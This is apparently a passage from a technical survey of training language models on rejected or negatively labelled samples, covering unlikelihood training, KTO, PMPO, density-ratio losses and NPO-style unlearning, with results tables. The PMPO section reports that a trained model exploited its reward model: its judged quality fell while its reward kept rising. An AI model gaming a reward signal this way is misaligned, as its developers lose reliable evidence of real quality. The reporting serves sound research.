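Welleck and colleagues derived the combined effect of the likelihood and unlikelihood terms. A token that is neither correct nor negative has its logit pushed by

$$p_j\left(\alpha\frac{p}{1-p}-1\right)$$

With $\alpha=1$, this is positive whenever the negative token's probability is above 0.5. The table shows an invented example with one step of size 1.

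| Token | Before | Likelihood only | Likelihood and unlikelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 10% | 35% | 57% |
| Negative | 80% | 51% | 25% |
| Other A | 6% | 8% | 11% |
| Other B | 4% | 5% | 7% |

The other tokens gain probability in both cases because the negative token loses so much. But likelihood training alone lowers their logits, while the combined loss raises them and nearly doubles their probability, even though nobody has said that A or B is a good continuation. If A is a different mistake, the penalty has made it more likely.

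Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) saw something similar when they applied the method to chatbots in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*. On a task where the chatbot draws on an encyclopaedia passage, a penalty for copying reduced the share of copied phrases from 44% to 23%, but repetition within the reply rose from 1.4% to 3.7%.

Another penalty targeted words that the chatbot used more often than people do. At one setting, the most frequent words fell from 49% of its output to 43%, close to the human figure of 40%. Nearly all of the difference went to the next most frequent group, which rose from 28% to about 34%, above the human figure of 30%. Rarer words gained only about one percentage point. The penalty specified which words to use less, and the model's existing preferences mostly determined which words replaced them.

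### The repetition and contradiction experiments

Welleck and colleagues' main results are below. Beam search keeps several partial continuations at once and returns the most probable one. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 25 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely words.

| Training | Repeats, greedy | Repeats, beam search | Perplexity |
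| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary likelihood | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.6 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.9 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.4 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.7 |

The penalty removed most of the repetition with little increase in perplexity, and training on the model's own output helped more than training on human text. Crowdworkers preferred the model with both penalties to the ordinary model in 82% of comparisons when both models used beam search.

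The ordinary model with random sampling is a stronger baseline, and it needs no retraining. Only 1.5% of its four-word sequences were repeats when it sampled from the most likely words that together make up 90% of the probability. Crowdworkers preferred the unlikelihood model to this baseline in 47 of 80 comparisons, which is not statistically significant. Other language researchers preferred the unlikelihood model in 30 of 36.

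Repetition is easy to detect automatically. Li and colleagues' work on contradiction is closer to preference training, because it uses human labels and penalises whole sentences. Their dataset contained sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, is neutral towards it, or contradicts it. They used about 110,000 contradictions as rejected samples and the other pairs as accepted samples for ordinary likelihood training. The baseline was the same chatbot trained only on ordinary conversation.

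| On held-out sentence pairs | Baseline | With unlikelihood |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity of contradictions | 12.5 | 248.9 |
| Perplexity of neutral sentences | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Neutral sentence more probable than contradiction | 18% | 78% |
| Natural entailment more probable than contradiction | 72% | 96% |

The baseline model assigned higher probability to contradictions than to neutral sentences, which Li and colleagues attribute to the many words a contradiction shares with the sentence it contradicts. After unlikelihood training, "I love running" had a perplexity of 227 when the speaker had said they did not like running, and 3 when the speaker had said they did. The model had learned something about the relation between the two sentences, not just which sentences to avoid, and it applied this to pairs outside the training set.

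The effect was smaller in full dialogues. The perplexity of contradictions rose from 36 to 64, and the model ranked neutral sentences above contradictions 70% of the time, up from 37%. These tests also scored sentences that the researchers supplied, so they do not measure how often the chatbot contradicted itself in conversation. The baseline also had no training on the accepted sentences, but this probably explains little of the gain in the sentence-pair test, because accepted sentences became slightly less probable there.

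Unlikelihood training requires someone to list the negative tokens, which is hard for a quality such as toxicity. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) added a reinforcement learning reward that requires only a score for the whole text. With the small GPT-2 model, this reduced repetition under greedy decoding from 5.6% with unlikelihood alone to between 0.5% and 0.9%. But the paper tested this only on repetition.

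### Loops in reasoning models

Repetition became less of a problem as models grew and their training data improved, but it returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of steps before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) attributes this partly to training data full of backtracking and reflection, which are cyclic.

The shape of the unlikelihood penalty suits the problem of repetition. Each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable, so tokens deep inside a loop have probabilities close to 1. Unlikelihood pushes these probabilities down at nearly full strength, while gradient ascent hardly pushes at all. *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop* (2026) collects repeated segments from a model's own answers and replays each with the text that led to it. The penalty applies only to the repeated segment and excludes end-of-response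 tokens, so the model does not learn to avoid stopping.

Other developers use pairwise losses to reduce repetition. *Jais 3* (2026) describes a family of Arabic-centric models whose training includes a short stage of Final Token Preference Optimization, a preference loss on pairs drawn from the model's own loops. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) uses DPO with correct answers as the chosen responses and versions containing 2, 4, 8 or 16 repetitions as the rejected ones, and reports large reductions in repetition. DPO can reduce repetition even though it pushes only weakly on near-certain tokens, because it can still act at the start of a loop, where the next token is less certain.

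### Penalising whole responses

Unlikelihood's penalty grows with a token's probability, which suits loops but is awkward for ordinary rejected responses. Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is Sydney", giving "of" a probability of 0.99 and "Sydney" 0.3. Unlikelihood pushes "of" down with strength 0.99 and "Sydney" with strength 0.3, whereas gradient ascent uses strengths of 0.01 and 0.7. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026) objects to plain unlikelihood on these grounds, because grammatical words occur in both sound and flawed reasoning, and penalising them can damage the model's general ability.

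*Pivot-SD* (2026) penalises only selected tokens in a failed answer, since failed answers often contain valid algebra. It also caps each penalised token's probability $p$ slightly below 1, because the loss becomes infinite if $1-p$ rounds to zero.

*Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (Mu, Zeng et al., 2026) argues that the gradient can explode. Compared with ordinary training, unlikelihood multiplies the gradient on every token other than the penalized one by $p/(1-p)$, which is 99 when $p=0.99$. But those other tokens share only 1% of the probability, so their gradients add up to 0.99 in magnitude, and the gradient on the logits stays bounded. A more likely danger is that a fluent wrong solution contains thousands of near-certain tokens, each of which is penalized at almost full strength.

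Mu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models on correct solutions that had low probability under the model, and penalised wrong solutions that had high probability. They gave the penalty a weight of only 0.0001. The scores are averages over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | 1.5B model | 7B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 20.2% | 35.7% |
| Selected correct solutions | 26.2% | 38.8% |
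| Selected correct solutions and unlikelihood | 25.6% | 37.0% |

Choosing better correct solutions produced the whole gain, and the penalty slightly reduced it. Mu and colleagues included the penalty mainly to keep the model's answers varied for later reinforcement learning. After that stage, the smaller model scored 29.0% with the penalty and 28.4% without it, and the larger model scored 41.3% in both cases.

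A penalty that grows with confidence may still be right when one particular answer is wrong. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Depending on the model, 37% to 71% of the answers that had been correct without the "not" stayed the same when it was added. Models made this mistake more often when they had been more confident in the original answer. The paper's training objective requires a larger shift for more confident answers, and it reduced these mistakes with less damage to general ability than standard fine-tuning.

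### Comparisons with pairwise losses

*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) compares penalty shapes most directly. Sun trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO and added a penalty on a third response, which the reference model produces by greedy decoding. The penalty applies only while the model assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one. NPO and SimNPO are losses from machine unlearning, which tries to make models forget particular text. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 at the best setting found for each penalty.

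| Training | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| DPO alone | 41.84% |
| DPO and unlikelihood | 41.36% |
| DPO and NPO | 43.94% |
| DPO and SimNPO | 46.35% |

One possible reason is that a greedy response consists largely of tokens the model is sure of, and unlikelihood has its largest gradients on those tokens. NPO and SimNPO keep the factor $1-p$ for each token, so their gradients are small on near-certain tokens. Their gradients also shrink as the whole response becomes improbable. Sun did not test this explanation, and nobody had labelled the third response as bad. The result is evidence against using unlikelihood to penalize a model's ordinary answers, but we can conclude little from it about using unlikelihood on loops.

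Work on secure code points to the choice of tokens as well. *Teaching an Old LLM Secure Coding* (2025) compares SafeCoder, a set of models trained with unlikelihood on insecure code, with models trained on a new dataset of insecure programs and their corrected versions. These are the shares of programs with at least one security issue on one benchmark, for the StarCoder2-7B model:

| Training | Programs with a security issue |
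| --- | --- |
| None | 56.3% |
| SafeCoder (unlikelihood, older data) | 49.8% |
| Fine-tuning on secure programs only | 31.6% |
| DPO | 31.8% |
| Localized preference optimization | 11.4% |

The data probably explains most of DPO's large apparent advantage over unlikelihood, because fine-tuning on the new secure programs did just as well as DPO without any rejected samples. The last method, also pairwise, applies the preference loss only to tokens that differ between the secure and insecure versions, and trains on the remaining secure tokens with ordinary likelihood. Without the restriction to differing tokens, the figure went back up to 32.0%. Without the ordinary likelihood term, it fell further, to 8.0%, but the share of programming problems the model solved on its first attempt dropped from 38.9% to 27.4%.

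## Objectives with separate terms for accepted and rejected samples

When a user gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-down, the developer learns that the answer was bad but gets no better answer to compare it with. Losses with separate terms for accepted and rejected samples can still use this feedback because they score each sample by itself, whereas DPO needs both a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt.

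### KTO's loss and its reference point

Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) is a common baseline for training on single labels. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, based it on prospect theory, a psychological theory in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. In the compact form that *SLIME* (2026) gives, the loss for one sample is

$$w(y)=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta(y)-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } y \text{ is accepted}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta(y)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is rejected}\end{cases}$$

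As before, $\Delta(y)$ is the change in the response's log-likelihood since training began. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much accepted and rejected samples count.

The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence from the reference model, which equals the average $\Delta$ of the model's own outputs. Sampling those outputs is slow, so KTO uses a rough estimate. It matches each prompt in a batch with the response to a different prompt, averages $\Delta$ over these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative result with zero. Suppose an accepted answer's log-likelihood has risen by 6, but mismatched answers have also risen by 4 on average because the model has picked up their general style. KTO then counts a gain of only 2. Accepted and rejected samples share this reference point, so their terms are not fully independent, but the training data doesn't need both an accepted and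 a rejected answer to the same prompt.

For the pair in the first table of outcomes, with $\beta=0.1$, both weights at 1 and $z_0=0$, the KTO loss is 1.00 before training, 0.71 in outcome A and 0.77 in outcome B. KTO therefore ranks A above B, which DPO cannot do, but it also ranks B above no training. A separate term for accepted samples does not rule out likelihood displacement. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that accepted and rejected samples both become less likely if the learning rate is too high.

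KTO also differs from DPO in the shape of its loss. The table compares how strongly KTO and a version of it that uses $-\log\sigma$, the function in DPO, push up the probability of an accepted sample.

| $\Delta-z_0$ | Push under KTO | Push with $-\log\sigma$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −40 | 0.002 | 0.098 |
| −20 | 0.010 | 0.088 |
| 0 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| +20 | 0.010 | 0.012 |
| +40 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

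Both pushes on an accepted sample fade once it has become much more likely, and KTO's also fades when the sample has become much less likely. For a rejected sample, both pushes fade once it has become much less likely, and KTO's also fades when it has become much more likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that KTO's additional fading protects the model from mislabelled data, since an accepted sample that keeps losing probability may be mislabelled. KTO may also fail to learn from samples that are correct but hard to learn.

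The parts of the loss were tested by training a Mistral-7B derivative on UltraFeedback, with each preference pair split into one accepted and one rejected sample. The scores are for grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and difficult reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard).

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning only | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
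| KTO, one response per prompt | 50.0% | 49.9% |
| KTO without the reference point | 49.5% | 49.0% |
| KTO with $-\log\sigma$ | 42.5% | 43.2% |

The version of KTO with $-\log\sigma$ keeps the separate terms and the reference point but scores about the same as DPO. On these two tests, most of KTO's advantage apparently came from how its gradient shrinks rather than from its separate terms for accepted and rejected samples.

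### Unbalanced labels

Real feedback rarely contains equal numbers of good and bad labels. With $n_D$ accepted and $n_U$ rejected samples, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

$$1\le\frac{\lambda_D n_D}{\lambda_U n_U}\le\frac32$$

If there are ten rejected samples for every accepted one, each accepted sample gets a weight of 10 to 15. This range comes from experiments and may not suit tasks such as preventing toxicity, where avoiding bad output matters more than producing good output.

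Ethayarajh et al. ran most of their KTO experiments on data split from preference pairs, so they also tested whether the method depended on having pairs. They discarded up to 90% of the accepted samples before training Llama-7B, which left most rejected samples without a partner. At 90%, they raised $\lambda_D$, the weight on accepted samples, to 13.33 to correct the imbalance. The model still did better than one trained with DPO on all the pairs. A few heavily weighted accepted samples can apparently replace many, but the experiment does not show that accepted samples are unnecessary, because their total weight stayed slightly above that of the rejected ones.

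Performance depends heavily on these weights. In the UltraFeedback experiment, halving $\lambda_D$ so that rejection counted twice as much as acceptance cut the BIG-Bench Hard score from 52.6% to 30.5%. Doubling it instead lowered the score to 45.3%. Developers who want to use KTO mainly to suppress bad outputs should therefore check how it affects the model's other behavior.

Later methods have built on KTO, including *MR-Align* (2025), which aims to make reasoning models more factual and cites KTO's robustness to unbalanced labels.

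### Deriving PMPO from the probability of a good outcome

KTO needs accepted samples to keep the model usable. In *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024) wanted a loss that works with only accepted or only rejected samples. Their method, PMPO, was developed at Google DeepMind and is a preference-based form of maximum a posteriori policy optimisation, an earlier reinforcement learning algorithm.

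The derivation starts with a simple goal, which is to maximise the probability that a response is good. Let $p(S\mid y)$ be the probability that raters would call response $y$ good, leaving out the prompt for brevity. The model should maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[p(S\mid y)\big]$$

PMPO improves on the reference model in two steps. It first works out what the reference model's outputs would look like if one kept only the good ones. By Bayes' rule, that distribution is

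$$q(y)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,p(S\mid y)}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the share of the reference model's outputs that are good. It then trains the model to imitate $q$ by maximising $\mathbb{E}_q[\log\pi_\theta(y)]$. With yes-or-no labels, this is just supervised fine-tuning on accepted samples, and rejected samples play no part.

To bring them in, Abdolmaleki and colleagues rewrite "good" as "not bad", replacing $p(S\mid y)$ with $1-p(\text{bad}\mid y)$. If $Z'=1-Z$ is the share of bad outputs, the same objective becomes

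$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log\pi_\theta]=\frac{1}{1-Z'}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log\pi_\theta]-Z'\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\log\pi_\theta]\Big)$$

In words, imitating the good outputs is the same as imitating all outputs and subtracting the bad ones. Apart from a constant, $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[\log\pi_\theta]$ is the negative of the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$. Rescaling by $(1-Z')/Z'$ leaves

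$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[\log\pi_\theta]-\frac{1}{Z'}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$$

The first part lowers the probability of rejected samples and the KL term holds the rest in place. Since $Z'$ varies between prompts and is usually unknown, PMPO replaces $1/Z'$ with a constant $\beta$. The full objective to maximise combines the two forms:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{accepted}}[\log\pi_\theta]-(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rejected}}[\log\pi_\theta]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$$

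Setting $\alpha=1$ uses accepted samples alone, and $\alpha=0$ uses rejected samples alone, as does D2O, the method in *Negating Negatives*.

### Why rejected samples need the KL term

Suppose the reference model gives answer A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and raters reject only C. Then $Z'=0.2$, so the KL term has a weight of 5. Writing $a$, $b$ and $c$ for the new probabilities, and leaving out constants, the objective for rejected samples is

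$$-\log c+5\,(0.5\log a+0.3\log b+0.2\log c)=2.5\log a+1.5\log b$$

The terms in $\log c$ cancel. The maximum is at 62.5% for A, 37.5% for B and zero for C, which is the reference model's distribution with C removed and the rest rescaled. A and B keep their original ratio of 5 to 3, whereas the squeezing effect would have favoured A.

C would keep 11% of the probability with a weight of 10, but with a weight of 2, the coefficient of $\log c$ would be −0.6, and the objective would grow without limit as $c$ approached zero. In a real network, all answers depend on the same parameters, so continually lowering C's probability can also damage A and B.

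The log-likelihood of an accepted sample cannot rise above zero, and raising it lowers the total probability of all other answers because probabilities sum to one. Training can lower the log-likelihood of a rejected sample without limit, and doing so does not specify which answers should become more likely instead.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters. RLHF uses $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which averages over the new model's outputs, while PMPO averages over the reference model's outputs. If the reference model gives two answers a probability of 50% each and training cuts one of them to 0.1%, PMPO's divergence is 2.8 and RLHF's is 0.7. As that probability approaches zero, PMPO's divergence grows without limit, but RLHF's never exceeds 0.7, so it could not balance an unlimited reward for removing an answer.

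The anchor also distinguishes PMPO from IPO, a pairwise relative of DPO. Abdolmaleki and colleagues show that with $\alpha=\tfrac12$, both methods push the chosen and rejected responses equally hard, but IPO penalises the squared difference between the two changes in log-likelihood. That difference stays the same if both log-likelihoods fall by the same amount. PMPO's penalty rises when responses that the reference model often gives become less likely, so it works against likelihood displacement.

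This protection depends on a good estimate of the divergence. For language models, PMPO compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, at each position of a response sampled from the reference model. When this comparison is impossible, PMPO needs many samples from the reference model to estimate the divergence well.

### PMPO's experiments

To test the role of the KL term, Abdolmaleki and colleagues tried KL weights of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 on simulated control tasks such as making a humanoid figure run, stand or walk. In each situation, the current policy proposed four actions, and a learned value function ranked them. PMPO treated the top two as accepted and the bottom two as rejected.

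| Samples used | Effect of the KL weight |
| --- | --- |
| Accepted only | Little effect at any value |
| Rejected only | Needed a weight above 1 to learn well |
| Both | Learned at a wider range of values, but needed more than 0.5 for the best results on all tasks |

The threshold for rejected samples agrees with the derivation. Averaged over the reference model's outputs, the KL term raises log-likelihoods with weight $\beta$ and the rejection term lowers them with weight 1, so the net effect is to lower them when $\beta$ is below 1. Since half of the actions counted as rejected, the theoretical value $1/Z'$ was 2. The other experiments with rejected samples alone used this weight, and the policies performed well without any accepted samples. Pairwise DPO also worked well when the policy chose from a fixed set of actions, but it learned slowly when actions were continuous.

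One experiment used a simulated robot arm that stacks coloured blocks using camera images. Training used a fixed record of 140,000 episodes from an earlier run, with no new exploration. A value function labelled the steps in the first 40,000 episodes as accepted or rejected. Imitation, which replaced the KL term, used all 140,000.

| Training signal | Average reward |
| --- | --- |
| Imitation of all episodes | 24 |
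| Accepted samples only | 27 |
| Accepted samples and imitation | 26 |
| Rejected samples and imitation | 77 |
| All three | 93 |

This dataset is especially well suited to learning from rejected samples, as Abdolmaleki and colleagues acknowledge. The labelled episodes came from early in the run and included too few good examples to learn the task from accepted samples alone. The remaining 100,000 episodes presumably contained much better behaviour, but imitating every episode also copied the early mistakes. Training against the rejected samples offset those mistakes while preserving the good behaviour.

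The experiment omits an obvious comparison, which is imitating only the episodes after the first 40,000. If that also scored around 77, rejection would have helped mainly by filtering the data. Even so, the setting is realistic, because a developer may have a large mixed dataset and labels for only a small, mostly bad part of it.

The language experiment used Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and PMPO used the top two as accepted samples and the other two as rejected samples. Training worked with accepted samples alone, and with rejected samples alone if the KL weight was large enough. Reward rose fastest when training used both, and reached a level competitive with DPO.

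Training on both accepted and rejected samples was also the quickest way to exploit the reward model. When GPT-4 compared the trained model with the original Gemma, the trained model's win rate rose and then fell partway through training, even though the model was still being trained for higher reward. Learning more efficiently from labels also means learning their errors more efficiently. The labels were also relative, since two of the four answers to each prompt counted as rejected even if all four were good.

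### Density-ratio losses

Another family of methods estimates how much more common a response is among accepted outputs than among rejected ones. Higuchi and Suzuki (2025) developed *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (DDRO) because DPO's assumption that human choices follow the Bradley-Terry model can be wrong. If raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of Bradley-Terry scores can represent their choices, and more data will not help. Higuchi and Suzuki wanted a statistically consistent method, meaning one whose model converges to the distribution of accepted responses as the data grows.

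DDRO assumes that the reference model is a mixture of accepted and rejected responses:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}=t\,p^++(1-t)\,p^-$$

Here $p^+$ and $p^-$ are the distributions of accepted and rejected responses, and $t$ is the share of accepted ones. DDRO estimates the ratio $p^-/p^+$. Rearranging the mixture and putting the model in training in place of $p^+$ gives

$$g_\theta=\frac{1}{1-t}\,\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\frac{t}{1-t}$$

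The loss is $\log(1+g_\theta)$ for accepted samples and $\log(1+1/g_\theta)$ for rejected ones, as in a classifier that separates the two groups. If the estimate is perfect, $\pi_\theta$ equals $p^+$, the reference model with its bad outputs removed. PMPO has the same target.

With $t=\tfrac12$ and $r=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the two losses simplify to $-\log(r/2)$ and $-\log(1-r/2)$. These are the likelihood and unlikelihood losses from 2019 with $r/2$ in place of a token's probability. In unlikelihood training, the softmax keeps the gradient on the logits bounded even when a bad token is nearly certain. That bound doesn't hold here, because a long response can be twice as likely as under the reference model and still be extremely improbable. The loss for a rejected sample goes to infinity as $r$ approaches 2, which is a rise of only 0.69 in log-likelihood.

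Higuchi and Suzuki saw spikes in the gradient during training and removed them by passing each loss through a log-sigmoid function, which limits its gradient. But in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026) point out that the guarantee of consistency no longer holds for the modified loss. They trace the instability to the ratio $p^-/p^+$, which is infinite if raters never accept a certain kind of response, because $p^+$ is then zero.

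DIL, whose two weights appeared earlier, uses a different ratio. *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) treats alignment as imitation of the chosen responses. Its reward is the ratio of a response's probability among the chosen responses to its probability under the reference model. The loss contrasts chosen responses with rejected ones, so it recovers this ratio only to the extent that rejected responses resemble the reference model's ordinary output.

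Relative density ratio optimization (RDRO), the method of Takahashi and colleagues, also compares accepted responses with the reference model but uses the full mixture:

$$\frac{p^+}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}=\frac{p^+}{\alpha p^++(1-\alpha)p^-}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of accepted responses, which DDRO calls $t$. The ratio can never exceed $1/\alpha$. If half of the reference model's answers are good, for example, removing the bad half can at most double the probability of a good one. The loss is

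$$\begin{aligned}\text{accepted:}\quad&(1+\alpha)\log(1+e^{\Delta})-\Delta\\ \text{rejected:}\quad&(1-\alpha)\log(1+e^{\Delta})\end{aligned}$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the version of DIL described earlier. With a larger $\alpha$, the model stops raising accepted samples sooner and pushes rejected ones down less. The next table compares RDRO with the original DDRO loss when half of the responses are accepted. Positive numbers are pushes in the intended direction.

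| $r=\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | DDRO, accepted | DDRO, rejected | RDRO, accepted | RDRO, rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1.9 | 1 | 19 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 1 | undefined | −0.36 | 0.45 |

RDRO's push on a rejected sample stays below 0.5, and its push on an accepted sample reverses once the sample becomes more than twice as likely as before. These built-in limits replace the KL term.

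Both DDRO and RDRO assume that the share of good answers is the same for every prompt. That is unlikely, since a model answers easy questions well far more often than hard ones. Takahashi and colleagues note that their datasets may violate the assumption, but the exact value of $\alpha$ made little difference to their results.

### Comparisons with DPO on the same data

Researchers compare these losses with DPO on equal terms by splitting preference pairs into individually labeled samples. The table shows win rates, but only numbers in the same row are comparable because the opponents and judges differ between studies.

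| Separate-term method | Model | DPO | Separate terms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KTO, GPT-4 as judge | Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 65.2% |
| KTO, human judges | Mistral-7B | 62.1% | 72.9% |
| DDRO | Pythia-6.9B | 58.0% | 64.1% |
| DDRO | LLaMA-7B | 55.6% | 59.7% |
| RDRO | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.1% | 5.3% |
| RDRO | Qwen2.5-3B | 12.4% | 8.8% |
| RDRO | Llama-3B | 10.1% | 12.7% |
| RDRO | Llama-8B | 16.0% | 17.1% |

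Splitting the pairs discards the information about which responses belong together, but the separate-term methods still usually did at least as well as DPO. The two Qwen models are a clear exception. On Mistral-7B, KTO kept its lead even with only one response per prompt, which cut the training data by 72%. DDRO's gains were mostly confined to these win rates, and it scored within about 2 points of DPO on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

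Training settings may matter as much as the choice of loss. On a version of UltraFeedback with single labels, Higuchi and Suzuki's KTO models beat their DDRO models by about 14 to 15 points in win rate. Takahashi and colleagues got the opposite result on the same dataset with Llama-8B, with win rates of 9.3% for KTO and 15.7% for DDRO. The two studies used different models and opponents, and KTO's learning rate was ten times lower in the newer one. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend the higher rate.

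Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to outperform KTO when preference data is clean and consistent, because KTO may then ignore hard examples that are worth learning.

These comparisons also don't test the main attraction of single labels, which is that each response can be labeled without a second one to compare it with. In the UltraFeedback pairs that Higuchi and Suzuki split, the chosen response was the highest-scoring of four and the rejected one was picked at random from the dataset's responses to that prompt, so many "rejected" samples were probably decent answers. A rater judging each answer by itself could have accepted both or rejected both. The single-label version of UltraFeedback has just one response per prompt, which is closer to ordinary user feedback. RDRO scored 17.3% on that version with Llama-8B, while DPO, which needs pairs, could not have used it.

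## Training on rejected samples alone

PMPO can learn from rejected samples alone if its KL penalty is strong enough. Other methods that do this anchor the model in different ways. They were designed to avoid the failures of gradient ascent, the most direct way to make a bad output less likely.

### Collapse under gradient ascent

Much of the evidence comes from machine unlearning, where the goal is to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain text. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented author biographies, each with 20 questions and answers. They took a Llama-2-7B chat model that had learned all the biographies and ran gradient ascent on 5% of them. The model soon lost its general abilities and began to write gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse.

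Even the forgetting improved only briefly. TOFU measures forgetting by comparing the model with one that never saw the biographies. That model answers fluently but wrongly, so a model that produces gibberish doesn't resemble it.

This happens because gradient ascent has no natural stopping point. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in a simple logistic regression model, it keeps moving the parameters away from their initial values at a roughly constant rate.

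Gradient ascent can also achieve very little. *Negating Negatives* tests it on Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model built on Meta's LLaMA. The training made unsafe answers less likely, while a set of truthful answers served as the anchor. A separate harm-scoring model rated Alpaca's answers 1.36 before training and 1.21 afterwards, where lower is safer. The paper's own method, distributional dispreference optimization (D2O), reached −4.27.

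### The NPO loss

Zhang and colleagues take the DPO loss and delete the chosen response. Apart from a constant factor, what remains is negative preference optimization (NPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,\Delta(y)\big)$$

Here $\Delta(y)$ is again the change in the log-likelihood of $y$, the text to forget. The loss cannot fall below zero, and its gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight of $2\sigma(\beta\Delta)$. The table shows how this weight shrinks as the text becomes less likely.

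| Change in log-likelihood | Gradient ascent | NPO, $\beta=0.01$ | NPO, $\beta=0.1$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −10 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| −20 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| −50 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.01 |
| −100 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.0001 |

As $\beta$ approaches zero, the weight stays at 1 for longer and NPO turns into gradient ascent. The weight on a rejected response in NPO depends only on that response, whereas in DPO it also shrinks as the chosen response becomes more likely. The part of DIL's loss that applies to rejected responses is the NPO loss with $\beta=1$, up to a factor of 2.

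For a single text, NPO moves the model in the same direction as gradient ascent, but its steps keep getting shorter. In Zhang and colleagues' logistic regression analysis, the model's distance from its starting point under NPO grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. If all the constants were 1, 10,000 steps would move the model 10,000 units under gradient ascent and about 9 under NPO. So NPO greatly delays collapse, but it doesn't show the model what to write instead.

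A retain loss supplies some of that information through ordinary likelihood training on the biographies the model should remember. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that forgot successfully and kept most of the model's general ability. Forgetting counted as successful if a statistical test could not distinguish the model's behaviour on the forgotten biographies from that of a model that was never trained on them.

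Raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved forgetting as well as general ability. Forgetting got worse only when the weight was raised further, to 5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of a good answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model gives fluent answers with the wrong details. The method could forget 50% of the authors with a retain weight of 5, and 90% with a weight of 12.

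### Limits of NPO

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, object to measuring progress relative to the reference model. At the start of training, $\Delta$ is zero for every text, so every weight is 1 and NPO behaves just like gradient ascent. Later, two texts whose log-likelihoods have fallen by the same amount get the same weight, even if the model had memorised one and barely learned the other.

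Their alternative, SimNPO, replaces $\Delta$ with the average log-likelihood per token. With $\beta=1$ and no margin term, the weight before division by length is 0.95 for a text whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.9, and 0.02 for one with a typical probability of 0.01. The push is therefore strongest on text to which the model still assigns high probability.

Without a reference model, SimNPO has less to keep the trained model close to the original. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained with SimNPO often drift far from the original and lose much of their general ability, even with a retain loss. A gradient analysis in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) finds that NPO, in turn, forgets less strongly than gradient ascent but does less damage to the rest of the model.

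Unlearning benchmarks test whether a model has forgotten particular texts. Safety training should also teach the model to avoid harmful answers to requests that nobody has labelled.

### Harmful answers among the chosen responses

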